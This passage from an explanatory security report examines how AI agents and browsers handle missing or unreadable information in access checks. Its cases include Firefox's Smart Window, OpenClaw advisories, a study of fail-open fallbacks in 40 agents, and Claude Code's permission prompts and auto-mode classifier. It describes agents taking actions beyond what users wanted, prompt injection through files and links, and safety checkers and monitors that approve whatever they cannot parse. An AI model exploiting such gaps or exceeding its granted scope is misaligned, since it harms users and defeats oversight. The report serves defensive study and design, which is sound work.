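Other browser makers have had to make the same decision, and Mozilla's approach is the easiest to inspect because its code is public. In 2026 Mozilla began testing Smart Window, an optional Firefox window with an AI assistant. The code first checks whether the text the user enters looks like a web address. If it does, Firefox doesn't offer to send it to the assistant. Otherwise, a small language model on the user's computer classifies the text as navigation, a search or a chat. If this classifier fails, Firefox treats the text as a search.

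In Firefox's main address bar, chat is never the default action, so a person has to select it from the list. In the assistant's own input field, which Mozilla calls the Smart Bar, Firefox preselects chat when the classifier chooses it and, according to a Mozilla bug report, adds a search option after it.

Mozilla's fallback gives input less authority when the classifier returns no result, but the classifier can also misclassify input. A malformed address containing an instruction might fail the first check for an address, and the classifier might then label it a chat message. The user would still have to choose to send it from the main address bar, but pressing Enter could be enough in the Smart Bar.

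The consequences would probably be smaller than in Atlas. Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice* gives closing and organising tabs as examples of what the assistant can do when asked, and these could do much less harm than operating someone's email account.

In *Smart Window Beta Feedback*, a thread started by laustin, testers disagreed about the default. Mozilla staff explained that people could override the classifier with a menu. One tester wanted ordinary search to be the default and AI to need an extra key. Another complained that everything they typed went to Google unless they picked the assistant by hand. Because they had expected a private assistant, they considered this cautious fallback "a worst case scenario".

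Dia, another AI browser, also uses a small classifier on the user's computer. Pike, in *A Box of Many Inputs*, found that "leather shoes white soles" led to a search and "help me pick shoes" started a chat. He argued that many phrases are hard to sort this way. "Who framed Roger Rabbit" reads like a question, but someone typing it into a browser is probably looking for the film. A classifier like this detects whether text sounds like a question, which doesn't indicate who wrote it.

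Perplexity made ordinary search the default in its Comet browser on iPhones. Search Engine Land's *Perplexity’s Comet for iOS uses Google Search by default* attributes this to the quality of the results rather than to security. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said that phone users often want to find a site or a local business, and that Google is better at this.

Perplexity's Comet also asks for permission before its assistant browses. When someone types a task, they can choose to browse for themselves or let the assistant do it, and they can give permission for one occasion only, according to ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*. A misrouted address could still reach the assistant, but the assistant could not browse until the user allowed it.

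## What happens when the information an access rule needs is missing?

Atlas had the user's whole text but misread what kind of text it was. A program can also lack a fact that one of its access rules depends on, such as whether a message is private or whether a file is safe. In 2026, the OpenClaw project disclosed three flaws of this kind in its open-source personal agent.

People run OpenClaw on their own machines and send it instructions through chat services such as WhatsApp, Slack and Signal. A continuously running program called the *gateway* holds the connections to these services, according to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*. It also connects to the owner's other devices, which can let it use the camera, record the screen or get a location. A stranger whose messages reach the agent might therefore get it to do a lot.

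The gateway controls whose messages the agent acts on. OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* describes four policies for direct messages, which the gateway applies before processing a message. Under the default, "pairing", an unknown sender receives a code, and the agent ignores their messages until the owner approves the code. The owner can instead accept only listed senders, accept everyone, or turn direct messages off. Group chats have separate rules.

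### A message with no channel type

Mattermost is a workplace chat service. When someone posts a message, the gateway receives an *event*, a structured record that normally includes the channel type, which the gateway needs to choose a rule. By default, according to OpenClaw's documentation, an unknown person who writes privately has to go through pairing, while in a shared channel the agent responds only to listed senders who mention it.

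Before version 2026.5.6, an event with no channel type "could continue without applying the intended DM policy decision". The wording is from the advisory for CVE-2026-53837, which GCVE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')* reproduces. ("DM" means direct message.)

The advisory doesn't say whether the gateway applied the group rules instead, which might still have stopped a stranger, or no rule at all. It also doesn't explain how an event would lose its type. The official summary refers to attackers sending "crafted" events, but such an attack is rated as difficult in the severity scores.

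The gateway checks messages from its own control programs more strictly. It validates them against a fixed format and closes the connection if the first message is malformed. The Mattermost event handler needed a similar check for the field that determined which rule to use.

### A credential the program couldn't fetch

OpenClaw's command-line tools have to log in to a local or remote gateway, and the configuration file can hold a credential for each. OpenClaw's *Secrets management* describes how the owner can avoid writing a password in the file by using a *SecretRef*, a pointer to a credential stored elsewhere.

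A tool connecting to a gateway on the same machine looked for a credential in this order:

1. It checked the environment variables, which are settings kept outside the file.
2. It checked the file for a local credential.
3. If the owner had not set a local credential, it used the remote one.

The third step was meant as a convenience. But if the file contained a SecretRef and the tool couldn't fetch the credential, step 2 returned no value. The tool then used the remote credential, as if the owner had never set a local one. GCVE's *GHSA-QVR7-G57C-MRC7* (2026) reproduces the advisory for this flaw, CVE-2026-32970.

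OpenClaw's documentation had stated the rule correctly, allowing the remote credential when the local one "is unset". The code instead checked whether it had obtained a value for the local credential. Version 2026.3.11 tracks separately whether the owner configured a local credential and whether the program could fetch it.

A related code change, OpenClaw's *Gateway*, replaced "when" with "only when" in the documentation and added tests. One test gives the program a working remote credential and a SecretRef that cannot be resolved. The program passes if it stops with an error that names the local setting.

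This is the weakest example of added authority among the three cases. The maintainers did not confirm that anyone could get past the gateway's login this way, and a gateway that received the wrong credential might have rejected it. The harm would have depended on what the remote credential permitted and which program received it.

According to its current documentation, OpenClaw refuses to start if it can't fetch a credential it needs. If the fetch fails later, while OpenClaw is reloading its settings, it keeps the last complete set that worked. This seems a good compromise because the program keeps running on values its owner chose, although it might also keep using a password the owner was trying to replace.

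### A security scan that failed

Plugins add code to OpenClaw, whose security model generally treats a plugin as trusted once the owner has installed it. Installation is therefore an important time to check for malicious code. OpenClaw ran a security scan at that point, but up to version 2026.3.28 the installation could continue even if the scan failed (CVE-2026-41377).

OpenClaw 2026.3.31 changed the default so that failed scans and critical findings of dangerous code block installation unless the operator explicitly overrides them, according to the release notes. OpenClaw lists both as changes that could stop installations that used to succeed. So it seems that a scan could previously find dangerous code without preventing the installation, which made it closer to advice than to an access rule.

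Operators can now add a stricter check, off by default, by supplying their own policy program that returns allow, warn or block. OpenClaw's *Skills config* says that if the program times out, returns invalid data or omits its decision, OpenClaw always blocks the installation. OpenClaw's *Install plugins* adds that the old override no longer works, and that an operator can approve a warning but not a policy failure.

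INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62193* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a gap in this check. In versions from 2026.6.5, some of the installation code could skip the policy check altogether, in which case careful handling of bad answers gives no protection. Version 2026.6.9 fixed this.

### Absent, unreadable and not applicable

A program may have no value to work with for at least three reasons:

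- **Absent:** nobody supplied the information.
- **Unreadable:** the program tried to get the information and failed.
- **Not applicable:** the rule doesn't concern this action, so the program doesn't need the information.

In each of the OpenClaw cases, the code treated one of these states as another.

| Flaw | Actual state | State the code assumed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mattermost event | The channel type was absent | The direct-message policy was not applicable |
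| Local credential | The credential was unreadable | The credential was absent |
| Plugin scan | The scan result was unreadable | A scan result was not needed |

systemd made a similar error when it ignored the line User=0day and then acted as if the file had named no account. Craft CMS, a program for running websites, did something worse. When it couldn't connect to its database, it assumed that nobody had installed it yet and made parts of its installer available to anonymous visitors. GCVE lists this flaw as high severity because a visitor could use the installer to read passwords and keys. The attacker had to wait for a database failure, since the flaw gave them no way to cause one.

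This mistake is easy to make because many programming languages have a single value, often called *null*, for "nothing here". Suppose an agent orders office supplies, and a rule limits what it can spend from each account. The code might look like this:

```
limit = look_up_limit(account)
if limit is not null and price > limit:
    refuse
else:
    buy
```

The lookup returns null if the finance team has exempted the account from limits, if nobody has set a limit, or if the database is down. In all three cases, the agent can spend any amount.

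A better lookup returns a number when it finds a limit, and otherwise returns one of three labels:

```
result = look_up_limit(account)
if result is a number:
    buy only if price <= result
else if result is NOT_APPLICABLE:
    buy
else if result is ABSENT:
    buy only if price <= 50
else:
    refuse and report the error
```

The last branch handles UNREADABLE and any result the programmer did not foresee. Only NOT_APPLICABLE lets the agent ignore the limit, and the lookup returns it only after reading a record that exempts the account. This extends fail-safe defaults from the rule itself to the check for whether the rule applies. In the Mattermost case, the gateway should skip the direct-message policy only after reading a channel type that shows the message is not direct.

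The labels don't determine how a rule should treat missing information. In the example, the company chose a standard limit of 50. OpenClaw's documentation includes both permissive and restrictive defaults. If the owner leaves out the list of skills an agent may use, the agent can use all of them. If the owner turns on the installation policy without listing what it covers, the policy covers everything.

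An empty list differs from a missing one because somebody supplied it. OpenClaw treats an empty list of skills as permission to use none. But if a channel's list of permitted senders is empty, its slash commands (typed instructions that begin with a slash) are "effectively open". OpenClaw documents both conventions, but an owner who knows the first could easily guess the second wrong. Before version 2026.4.25, OpenClaw also had a flaw that let a device skip a check when it paired again with an empty list of permissions, so it could regain broader permissions than intended.

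Labels are also not enough when an attacker can delete information. nono, a tool that runs programs in a restricted environment, used two local files to verify downloaded add-on packs. It refused to load a pack if only one file was missing, but loaded it if both were. The advisory states, "Deleting security metadata should not make a pack easier to run." A program can't tell a deleted file from one that never existed just by looking for it, so the advisory recommended refusing any downloaded pack that lacked either file.

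Treating malformed data as missing is sometimes harmless. OpenClaw's policy program can attach a list of findings to its decision, and OpenClaw treats a malformed list as if there were none. This can't turn a block into permission, because the decision is in a separate field. The main risk is that an operator deciding whether to approve a warning will see fewer details.

### How serious were the OpenClaw flaws?

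The advisories rate the Mattermost flaw moderate and the other two low. The scores vary somewhat depending on the scorer and the version of the standard ten-point scale used.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-53837* (2026) lists the Mattermost flaw at 3.7 (low) on the older version of the scale and 6.3 (medium) on the newer one. The maintainers noted that its practical effect depended on how the owner had configured OpenClaw and whether less trusted people could reach the affected code. The record that GCVE reproduces lists the credential flaw at 2.5 on the older version and 2.0 on the newer one.

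The failed scan is the only case whose severity is really in dispute. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.3.31*, an advisory from a security company, scores it 5.1, or medium. The maintainers called it low because the operator had to choose an untrusted package and could see that the scan had failed. VulnCheck assumes a more passive operator in its score than the maintainers do in theirs. The maintainers' view seems more convincing, since VulnCheck's own description has the operator continuing "despite visible scan warnings". It would be less convincing for an installation that nobody was watching.

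CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation of the credential flaw in its March 2026 assessment. It also recorded no exploitation of the scan flaw in April, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-41377* (2026).

### How many flaws like these are on record?

In mid-October 2026, GCVE's database listed 129 records under CWE-636, the catalogue entry for failing open. The number of separate flaws is smaller because some have more than one record. The Mattermost flaw has an advisory and a withdrawn duplicate of it. The credential flaw has both an advisory and an official CVE record, and GCVE's *GHSA-VM29-7MQ3-9JRG* (2026) is a withdrawn duplicate of the advisory.

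Some of the records don't seem to belong there. One describes a flaw in HashiCorp Vault, a program for storing passwords and keys, that let an attacker exhaust its memory and crash it, but the record doesn't mention any loss of protection. Many others, including records of flaws in a WordPress plugin and in software for 5G phone networks, have nothing to do with AI agents.

The list also misses flaws filed under narrower entries, such as the skipped policy check in Amazon's tool server. It includes only flaws that somebody noticed and reported, so the 129 records are a poor guide to how often software fails open.

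## What happens when a model's own answer cannot be read, and how common is this?

Agent software also has to parse answers it requests from a language model. It may ask which tool to use next or whether an action is safe, and ordinary code then has to turn the model's text into a decision. The text might be empty, in the wrong format, or a refusal to answer. Sometimes the request fails and there is no text.

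Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how 40 popular open-source agents handle model replies they cannot read in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*. They looked at each *LLM call site*, their term for a place where a program builds a request, sends it to a large language model (LLM) and acts on the reply.

Programmers can usually rely on a function they call, because its code determines what it does. But a model may answer the same question differently the second time, and text inside the question can influence the answer. So a program can't rely on anything about the reply that it hasn't checked.

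Often no person will check the model's answer. Weng and colleagues divided the replies into 917 outputs and found that 48% either determine what the program does next or run as code. Of those, 73% never reach a person.

### Gemini CLI's safety checker

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, can edit files and run commands on a developer's machine. It has an optional safety checker, which Google's *Gemini CLI configuration* describes as an extra layer of protection against unintended actions. A model writes a security policy based on the user's request. Each time the agent proposes a tool call, the checker sends the proposal and the policy to a model, which should answer allow, deny or ask the user.

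Weng and colleagues found that the checker allows the action if the model's reply is empty or can't be parsed, or if the request fails. The code can return an answer at six points, and five of them return "allow". If the policy doesn't mention a tool, the checker gives the model an empty policy to judge by.

Suppose the agent proposes deleting a folder. The model replies with a paragraph explaining why this would break the policy, but doesn't put "deny" where the parser expects it. The checker then allows the deletion, although a person would read the reply as a denial.

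Two guards later in the program should have prevented this. Both block the action if a checker *throws an error*, meaning it stops and reports a failure instead of returning a result. But this checker catches its own errors, including those from failed requests, and returns "allow". The guards receive what looks like an ordinary approval, so they don't block the action.

As in MITRE's example of the unset user number, the guards' own code is correct, so reviewing it would not reveal the fault.

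There is a reasonable argument for Gemini CLI's design. The checker is off by default, so a user whose check fails is about as well protected as someone who never turned the checker on. If it blocked every action during a network outage, the agent would be useless until the connection returned.

But the people who turned the checker on wanted its protection, and they may be supervising the agent less closely because of it. The checker could also have defaulted to "ask the user", one of its three possible answers, which is safer than allowing the action.

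### Could ordinary code make the decision?

The setting that turns on the checker is named enableConseca. Conseca is also the name of a design that Google researchers Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) describe in *Contextual Agent Security*. In their design, a model writes the policy, but ordinary code enforces it.

For answering urgent work emails, for example, the model might write a rule that lets the agent send an email only if it comes from the user's account, goes to an address at the user's company, and has "urgent" in the subject line. The code compares each proposed command with these patterns and returns true or false, along with the reason the model gave for the rule. The policy lists what the agent may do and restricts everything else, which follows the principle of fail-safe defaults.

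This design has no model verdict to misread before each action. The program still has to parse the policy, but it can do that once, before the agent starts work. It also has to parse the agent's commands correctly. The prototype assumes the agent gives optional arguments last and in the right order.

Enforcement in code can also go wrong, as in Gemini CLI's separate policy engine, which uses written rules. The engine identifies some external tools by a name that joins a prefix, the server's name and the tool's name with underscores. It treats the first underscore after the prefix as the end of the server's name. If the server's name contains an underscore, the engine identifies the wrong server, and Google warns that this can make security policies "fail silently". It advises users to avoid underscores in server names.

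### Has Google changed the checker?

There is no public sign that it has. Releasebot's *Gemini CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists the changes in each version, and no entry from version 0.54.0 in August to version 0.64.0 on 14 October mentions how the checker handles a failure. Google's *Gemini CLI release notes* (2026), which give only the highlights of each version up to early August, don't mention it either. Most entries are a single line, so an entry for a broader change could cover a small one without mentioning it.

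Google did fix similar problems elsewhere in the program. Version 0.59.0 made the workspace trust check fail closed. Version 0.63.0 began to distinguish a missing configuration for external tool servers from a malformed one, the same kind of distinction that OpenClaw's credential code had failed to make.

Fewer people can now encounter the fault. Gemini CLI stopped serving free individual accounts and subscribers to two consumer plans on 18 June 2026, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*. Standard and Enterprise subscribers kept their access, but the fault affects them only if they turn the checker on.

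### Looking for a word in the reply

STORM is a research agent that writes encyclopedia-style articles. Before starting one, it asks a model whether the user's topic is appropriate. The prompt tells the model to reply "Yes." or to reply "No." with a numbered reason. The code rejects the topic if the reply begins with "No" and approves it otherwise.

As Weng and colleagues point out, a reply that begins with a lowercase "no" therefore approves the topic. A refusal that begins "I can't help with that" also approves it. A model probably refuses bad topics most often, so the check may fail most often on the topics it was meant to catch.

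STORM handles errors more carefully. If an error interrupts the check, the code shows the user a message that the topic is inappropriate. So the developer had considered what to do when the check breaks, but apparently not when the model gives an unexpected answer.

| What comes back from the model | Gemini CLI's safety checker | STORM's topic check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A refusal in the expected form | Blocks the action | Rejects the topic |
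| A refusal in a form the code doesn't recognise | Allows the action | Approves the topic |
| An empty reply | Allows the action | Approves the topic |
| An error instead of a reply | Allows the action | Rejects the topic |

The worst likely result in STORM is an article on a bad topic. Codewhale, a coding agent, has more authority. It searches each reply for a marker that opens a block of Python code and runs any code it finds without asking the user. The documentation calls this feature "sandboxed", meaning the code runs in a restricted environment, but Weng and colleagues found no sandbox.

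In ten tests, malicious text in a file never got Codewhale to run an attacker's code. Two of the replies were harmless refusals and one was off topic. In six others, the code did not run because the model mistakenly left out the closing marker that Codewhale needs to extract it.

In the remaining attempt, the model refused and mentioned the marker in its explanation. Codewhale looks for the marker anywhere in a reply, so it treated the refusal as a program and ran two fragments of the explanation as Python. Most English prose isn't valid Python and would only cause an error. A refusal that quoted the dangerous code would be more worrying, because Codewhale could run that code.

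In that case, the model did what its developers would want, but the software around it misread the answer. This might happen more often with a more cautious model, if it explains its refusals in more detail.

### How the study looked for missing checks

A missing check is harder to find by reading code than an existing one, because there is no code to see. Someone who reads the code first also tends to accept its omissions. Weng and colleagues therefore needed a list of what each call site should check, written without looking at the existing checks.

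The 40 agents include coding tools, research assistants, and programs that operate a browser or a personal account. Together they have 13.4 million lines of code. The authors used software to find 1,226 places that might call a model, and confirmed 496 of them as call sites. Four AI agents, each with a different view of the material, then analysed the call sites:

1. The first read the code and described what the call site was for, without describing how the code did it. The description had to remain true if someone replaced the prompt, the parser and the fallback.
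2. The second saw only this description. It worked out how the step could fail and proposed rules, which the study calls *constraints*, to prevent each failure.
3. The third saw only the code and listed the constraints that the code enforced.
4. The fourth compared the two lists.

The second agent could add a rule only if it gave a concrete failure that could occur without it. The rule also could not reject any legitimate reply or repeat another rule. For STORM's topic check, a suitable rule would be that the program approves a topic only after a clear yes.

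Three of the authors checked the agents' work, making 17,428 judgments in all. Two judged each item independently, and the third settled their 604 disagreements. The people who reviewed the expected constraints could not see the code either.

The two reviewers agreed closely by one measure, Gwet's AC1, scoring between 0.91 and 0.99 out of 1. Their agreement was lower by an older measure, Cohen's kappa, which fell to 0.33 on whether a description was free of implementation details. Weng and colleagues explain that kappa can be low when reviewers accept nearly everything, as they did here. This is a known problem, but the low score also suggests that the reviewers often disagreed about which few descriptions were faulty. The disagreement probably made little difference to the results, since leaving out the 48 descriptions that reviewers had flagged changed the main figure by less than one percentage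 point.

### How common are fail-open fallbacks?

The agents' code failed to meet 63% of the 2,699 expected constraints. The study calls each of these failures a *gap*.

| Type of gap | Share of expected constraints | What the code does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partial | 39% | Enforces the constraint only for some values, conditions or paths |
| Missing | 15% | Has nothing that corresponds to the constraint |
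| Conflicting | 5% | Permits what the constraint forbids |
| Misplaced | 4% | Enforces the constraint too late or too weakly |

Most of the programs check their models' replies. At 82% of call sites, the code checks something both before and after the call, but only 5.3% meet all of their expected constraints. Weng and colleagues explain that the code often checks whether a reply parses without checking whether its content is acceptable. Some checks also cover only one route through the program. For example, the coding agent SWE-agent limits the model to one action per reply but enforces this limit for only one of the possible reply formats.

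The 63% figure measures the code against a demanding standard that an AI system drafted, and is not the share of agent software that is unsafe. Many of the constraints concern quality, such as not putting an empty section in an article. Other analysts might have chosen somewhat different constraints.

Fail-open handling accounted for 146 of the 1,697 gaps that the study sorted into types, or about 9%. These gaps occurred at 128 call sites, about a quarter of the total, and in 30 of the 40 agents. Fail-open handling made up a larger share of the conflicting gaps, at 57 of 130, or about 44%. This makes sense because a fallback that approves whatever it can't read conflicts with a rule that requires clear approval.

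The study's category is broader than this report's definition. It covers any case in which the program should have rejected an invalid reply but substituted a default. In the study's example, JARVIS, a general-purpose assistant, asks a model whether it needs a tool and makes no tool call unless the reply contains "yes". This default withholds authority, so the 146 gaps include at least one harmless fallback and may include many more.

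The study also suggests why permissive fallbacks are so common. After a model replies, code most often extracts the usable part of the text (557 constraints) or handles errors and retries (479). Code that checks a value against a permitted list or range is much rarer (114). Programmers mostly wrote code to keep the agent running, the motive MITRE calls "fail functional".

### How many of them could cause harm?

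Weng and colleagues also examined by hand whether each gap could lead to an attack or a harmful mistake. They required a complete *threat chain*, meaning that the code has the defect, a real user or input can reach it, an attacker or a model error can produce the bad value, and the program acts on that value without another check.

Of the 146 fail-open gaps, 23 were exploitable in this sense. That is about 16%, close to the rate for gaps in general.

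But several gaps can affect the same model output, and an attack may depend on only one of them. The authors therefore considered the effect of fixing each gap separately. None of the fixes for the 23 exploitable fail-open gaps would have broken the threat chain, and one would have narrowed it. In the other 22 cases, the attack worked because of some other weakness.

With *unvalidated actions*, by contrast, the program carries out a proposed action without checking that it was among those offered. Fixing the 26 exploitable gaps of this type would have broken the chain in 19 cases and narrowed it in four. When the authors gave JARVIS an empty list of tools to choose from, the model invented identifiers that happened to belong to real tools elsewhere in the catalogue. JARVIS could read the reply but didn't compare it with the list, so it accepted the choice in all five runs.

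This is good evidence against treating every permissive fallback as an emergency. A developer with a week to spend on one of these agents would probably do better to add a check that each proposed action is allowed than to revise all the fallbacks.

It is weaker evidence that fail-open fallbacks are safe, partly because the authors excluded gaps that need a non-default configuration. Under that rule, Gemini CLI's checker should not count, since users have to turn it on. Safety checkers are often optional, as OpenClaw's installation policy also is, so the rule may remove many of the cases in which a fallback matters most. (The authors don't seem to have applied it uniformly. One of their working attacks uses a web-fetching feature of the assistant khoj that an administrator has to enable.)

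The study also looked for bad replies caused by attackers or model errors. Network failures fit neither category, but Gemini CLI's checker also allows the action when the network fails. The study excluded a gap if an independent check later in the program would stop the bad value. This is fair when measuring present risk, but the agent's safety then depends on nobody removing or weakening that check.

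### Did fixing the code help?

The authors grouped the 114 gaps that mattered to a threat chain into 60 *mechanisms*, each of which a developer could close with one fix. They then tried to trigger the mechanisms, mostly by running the agents with a real model, and succeeded with 38.

The software rarely prevented the harm in the other 22. In 15 of them, the model or the service running it declined to produce the harmful value. An agent's developer may switch models without changing any other code, and the next model might not decline.

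Weng and colleagues wrote a patch of 1 to 366 lines for each of the 38 mechanisms. Every patch stopped the original attack or error, and 23 also blocked every variation and related route. The other 15 were partial, in some cases because the program would have to judge what a text means, which fixed rules can't do reliably. Existing tests were available for 19 of the mechanisms, and the patched code passed them all.

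Three of the fixes only labelled untrusted text as something the model should not obey. The label stopped the unwanted effect in one case and made no difference in another. In the third, the model had not been following the text even without the label.

The experiment supports putting checks in code instead of relying on the model to behave. It provides very little evidence about fail-open fallbacks in particular, because at most one of the 146 fail-open gaps could have been among the mechanisms the authors patched.

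The authors sent their patches to the agents' maintainers. They also advised the maintainers of *frameworks*, the shared libraries on which developers build agents, because a safer default in a framework protects every agent that uses it. A framework should refuse a tool name or argument that the developer never declared. Its parsers should report an error when they can't parse a reply, and never treat it as free text instead. Its guards should return an explicit denial that other code can't mistake for an ordinary result.

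A denial also has to reach the code that carries out the action. In Skyvern, an agent that operates a web browser, the policy engine correctly denied a click in every test run, but the code that performs clicks never read the decision.

Weng and colleagues also recommend giving the model only the tools it needs for each call. Only 25% of the constraints that needed such a limit had one. The limit works even when the reply is parsed incorrectly, because a misread reply can't invoke a tool that wasn't provided for that call.

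## Is asking the user a safe fallback?

When software can't determine whether to permit an agent's action, it can show the user an *approval prompt*, which asks whether to permit that one action before it runs. Gemini CLI's safety checker has this option but doesn't use it for replies it can't parse. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user in many such cases.

### How Claude Code decides whether to ask

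Users of Claude Code can write deny rules to block actions, ask rules to require a prompt first, and allow rules to let actions run without one. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. If a developer denies all commands to Amazon's cloud service but allows one that only lists files, Claude Code blocks the listing too.

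Many commands match no rule. Claude Code runs a built-in set of read-only commands, such as those that list a folder's contents, without asking. In Manual mode, where the user reviews actions, it asks about most others.

Claude Code has to parse a command to determine whether the command is read-only. If it can't fully parse the command, it asks for approval "instead of treating the command as read-only". It also asks for approval for every command longer than 10,000 characters, because its analysis doesn't cover commands that long.

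It takes similar care with rules it can't interpret. An allow rule with an unusable file pattern approves nothing, while a deny rule with one still protects the exact path the user wrote. systemd, by contrast, ignored some restrictions it couldn't read.

Asking the user is a good fallback when the alternative is to let the command run. Nothing happens until a person agrees, so the prompt fails closed. But this only works if the user hasn't already said no, somebody is there to answer, and that person reads the question.

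### A question in place of a refusal

A developer who writes a deny rule has already decided that the command should not run. Salmon (2026), in *Claude Code flaw leaves deny rules vulnerable in long workflows*, reported that researchers had found in 2026 that Claude Code replaced deny rules with a general prompt to the user when a command was too complex to analyse. Anthropic fixed this.

Prompting the user was safer than running the command without asking, but it was failing open by MITRE's definition because Claude Code could have refused. Gidi Cohen, chief executive of the security company Bonfy.AI, argued in Salmon's article that where people approve automatically or are tired of prompts, the prompt turns "a supposed block into a soft suggestion".

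In April 2026 Anthropic also fixed a flaw involving *hooks*, programs that users can add to check each action. A hook that returned "ask" could override a deny rule, so the user was asked to approve something they had already forbidden. Deny rules now take priority.

If a program can't work out whether a deny rule applies, I think it should refuse.

 Asking is cautious only in comparison with allowing.

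### When nobody is there to answer

gptme is an agent that can work with code editors such as Zed. Before it runs a command or writes a file, it sends the editor a permission request. Bob (2026), in *Fail-Closed*, describes finding three places in gptme's code where an error in that request led to approval. If the request timed out, the connection dropped or the editor's answer was malformed, gptme logged a warning and went ahead.

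gptme had a test that passed only if an error led to automatic approval, so this behaviour was deliberate. The fix made the code refuse in all three places instead and renamed the test to match.

Bob lists some reasons a programmer might give for the original design: the user probably wants the agent to keep running, refusals would make it seem unreliable, and the user is watching anyway. Bob replies most convincingly to the last reason, pointing out that people use agents so that they don't have to watch every action.

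gptme still runs everything without asking if nobody has set up a permission server. This keeps older installations working. It is reasonable as long as gptme can distinguish a user who never set up permission requests from one whose requests are failing.

Bernstein, a program that starts and coordinates coding agents, uses a permissive default for some runs even when no error has occurred. Bernstein's *Permission modes* describes four modes, and only one asks the user about an action that matches no rule.

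| Mode | Intended use | Action that matches no rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| default | Someone is at the keyboard | Ask |
| auto | Scheduled jobs and other unattended runs | Allow |
| plan | Reviewing an agent's plan | Allow |
| bypass | A trusted agent on the developer's own machine | Allow |

No one can answer a prompt in an unattended run, so Bernstein's developers had to choose between allowing and refusing. They chose to allow, so an unattended agent can do anything its rules don't mention. The auto mode enforces all but the least serious rules, but allowing by default is still the kind of design Saltzer and Schroeder warned against.

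The documentation isn't entirely consistent about this. Its table for hooks lists "ask" as the result when no rule matches and the hook has no preference, explained as "default to safety". Bernstein is also more cautious about its own settings. If it doesn't recognise a mode's name, it logs a warning and uses the strictest mode.

According to Anthropic, when a developer runs Claude Code without an interactive session, it denies any action that needs approval unless the developer has supplied a rule or program that can approve it. A mode called dontAsk also turns approval prompts into denials. An unfamiliar command that would lead to a question in an interactive session can therefore be refused in an unattended run.

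To keep an agent within an agreed scope, OpenAI similarly advises developers to pause ambiguous actions for a person to approve and to "fail closed if review times out or becomes unavailable".

### When people approve by habit

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes the figure to usage data but doesn't give the sample or period. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%, also without explaining the method.

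A high approval rate doesn't show that people are careless, because most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless and a careful reviewer would approve it too. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual actions. But people can reject a plan because they dislike the approach, so the difference is weak evidence that they miss dangerous actions.

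Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and gave them coding work in a test environment. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated alternative to prompts, blocked 89% of the same commands.

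The testers also got worse as they saw more prompts. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

People might be more careful with their own projects, where they have something to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it used the study to justify making auto mode the default. Still, real users would have to be several times more attentive than these testers to catch even half of the dangerous commands.

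Other research supports the idea that attention declines with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period. Reviewing finished code differs from answering permission prompts, but software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts.

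Even an attentive user may not have enough information to answer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt may show only a short command that runs a script, not what the script will do.

In 80 cases the agent's actions had been approved automatically, sometimes because the user had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds of them. Anthropic found that automatic approval was also common in Claude Code. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to permit practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

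A program that asks too often can end up with less protection than one that asks rarely. Each prompt fails closed, but frequent prompts annoy people into removing them altogether.

### Auto mode: a model in place of the user

Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026, according to Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. It has since become the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. With some exceptions, an action goes through these steps:

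1. Claude Code applies the user's rules, but sets aside allow rules so broad that they would let the agent run arbitrary code.
2. It permits actions that only read and edits to files in the working folder.
3. It sends anything else to a *classifier*, a separate model that decides whether to block the action. In its first stage, the classifier gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first stage blocks the action, a second stage considers it again, reasoning step by step before it decides.

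The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so they can't sway the classifier toward approval. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might hide instructions.

Anthropic published error rates for the version it launched:

| Test set | Error | First stage only | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
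| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Blocks a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Allows a dangerous action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Allows a dangerous action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only overturn a block, so it reduces false alarms but misses more dangerous actions. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because it is based on 52 actions from real sessions. It is also the least precise figure, since 17% of 52 is only about nine actions.

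In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, if a user asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) and Claude tries to overwrite the project's history, the classifier might accept the request as permission. Atlas made a similar mistake about consent when it treated a pasted link as a command.

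Anthropic has continued to improve the classifier, whose miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% in a later test with the safety company Apollo Research. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What happens when the reviewer fails

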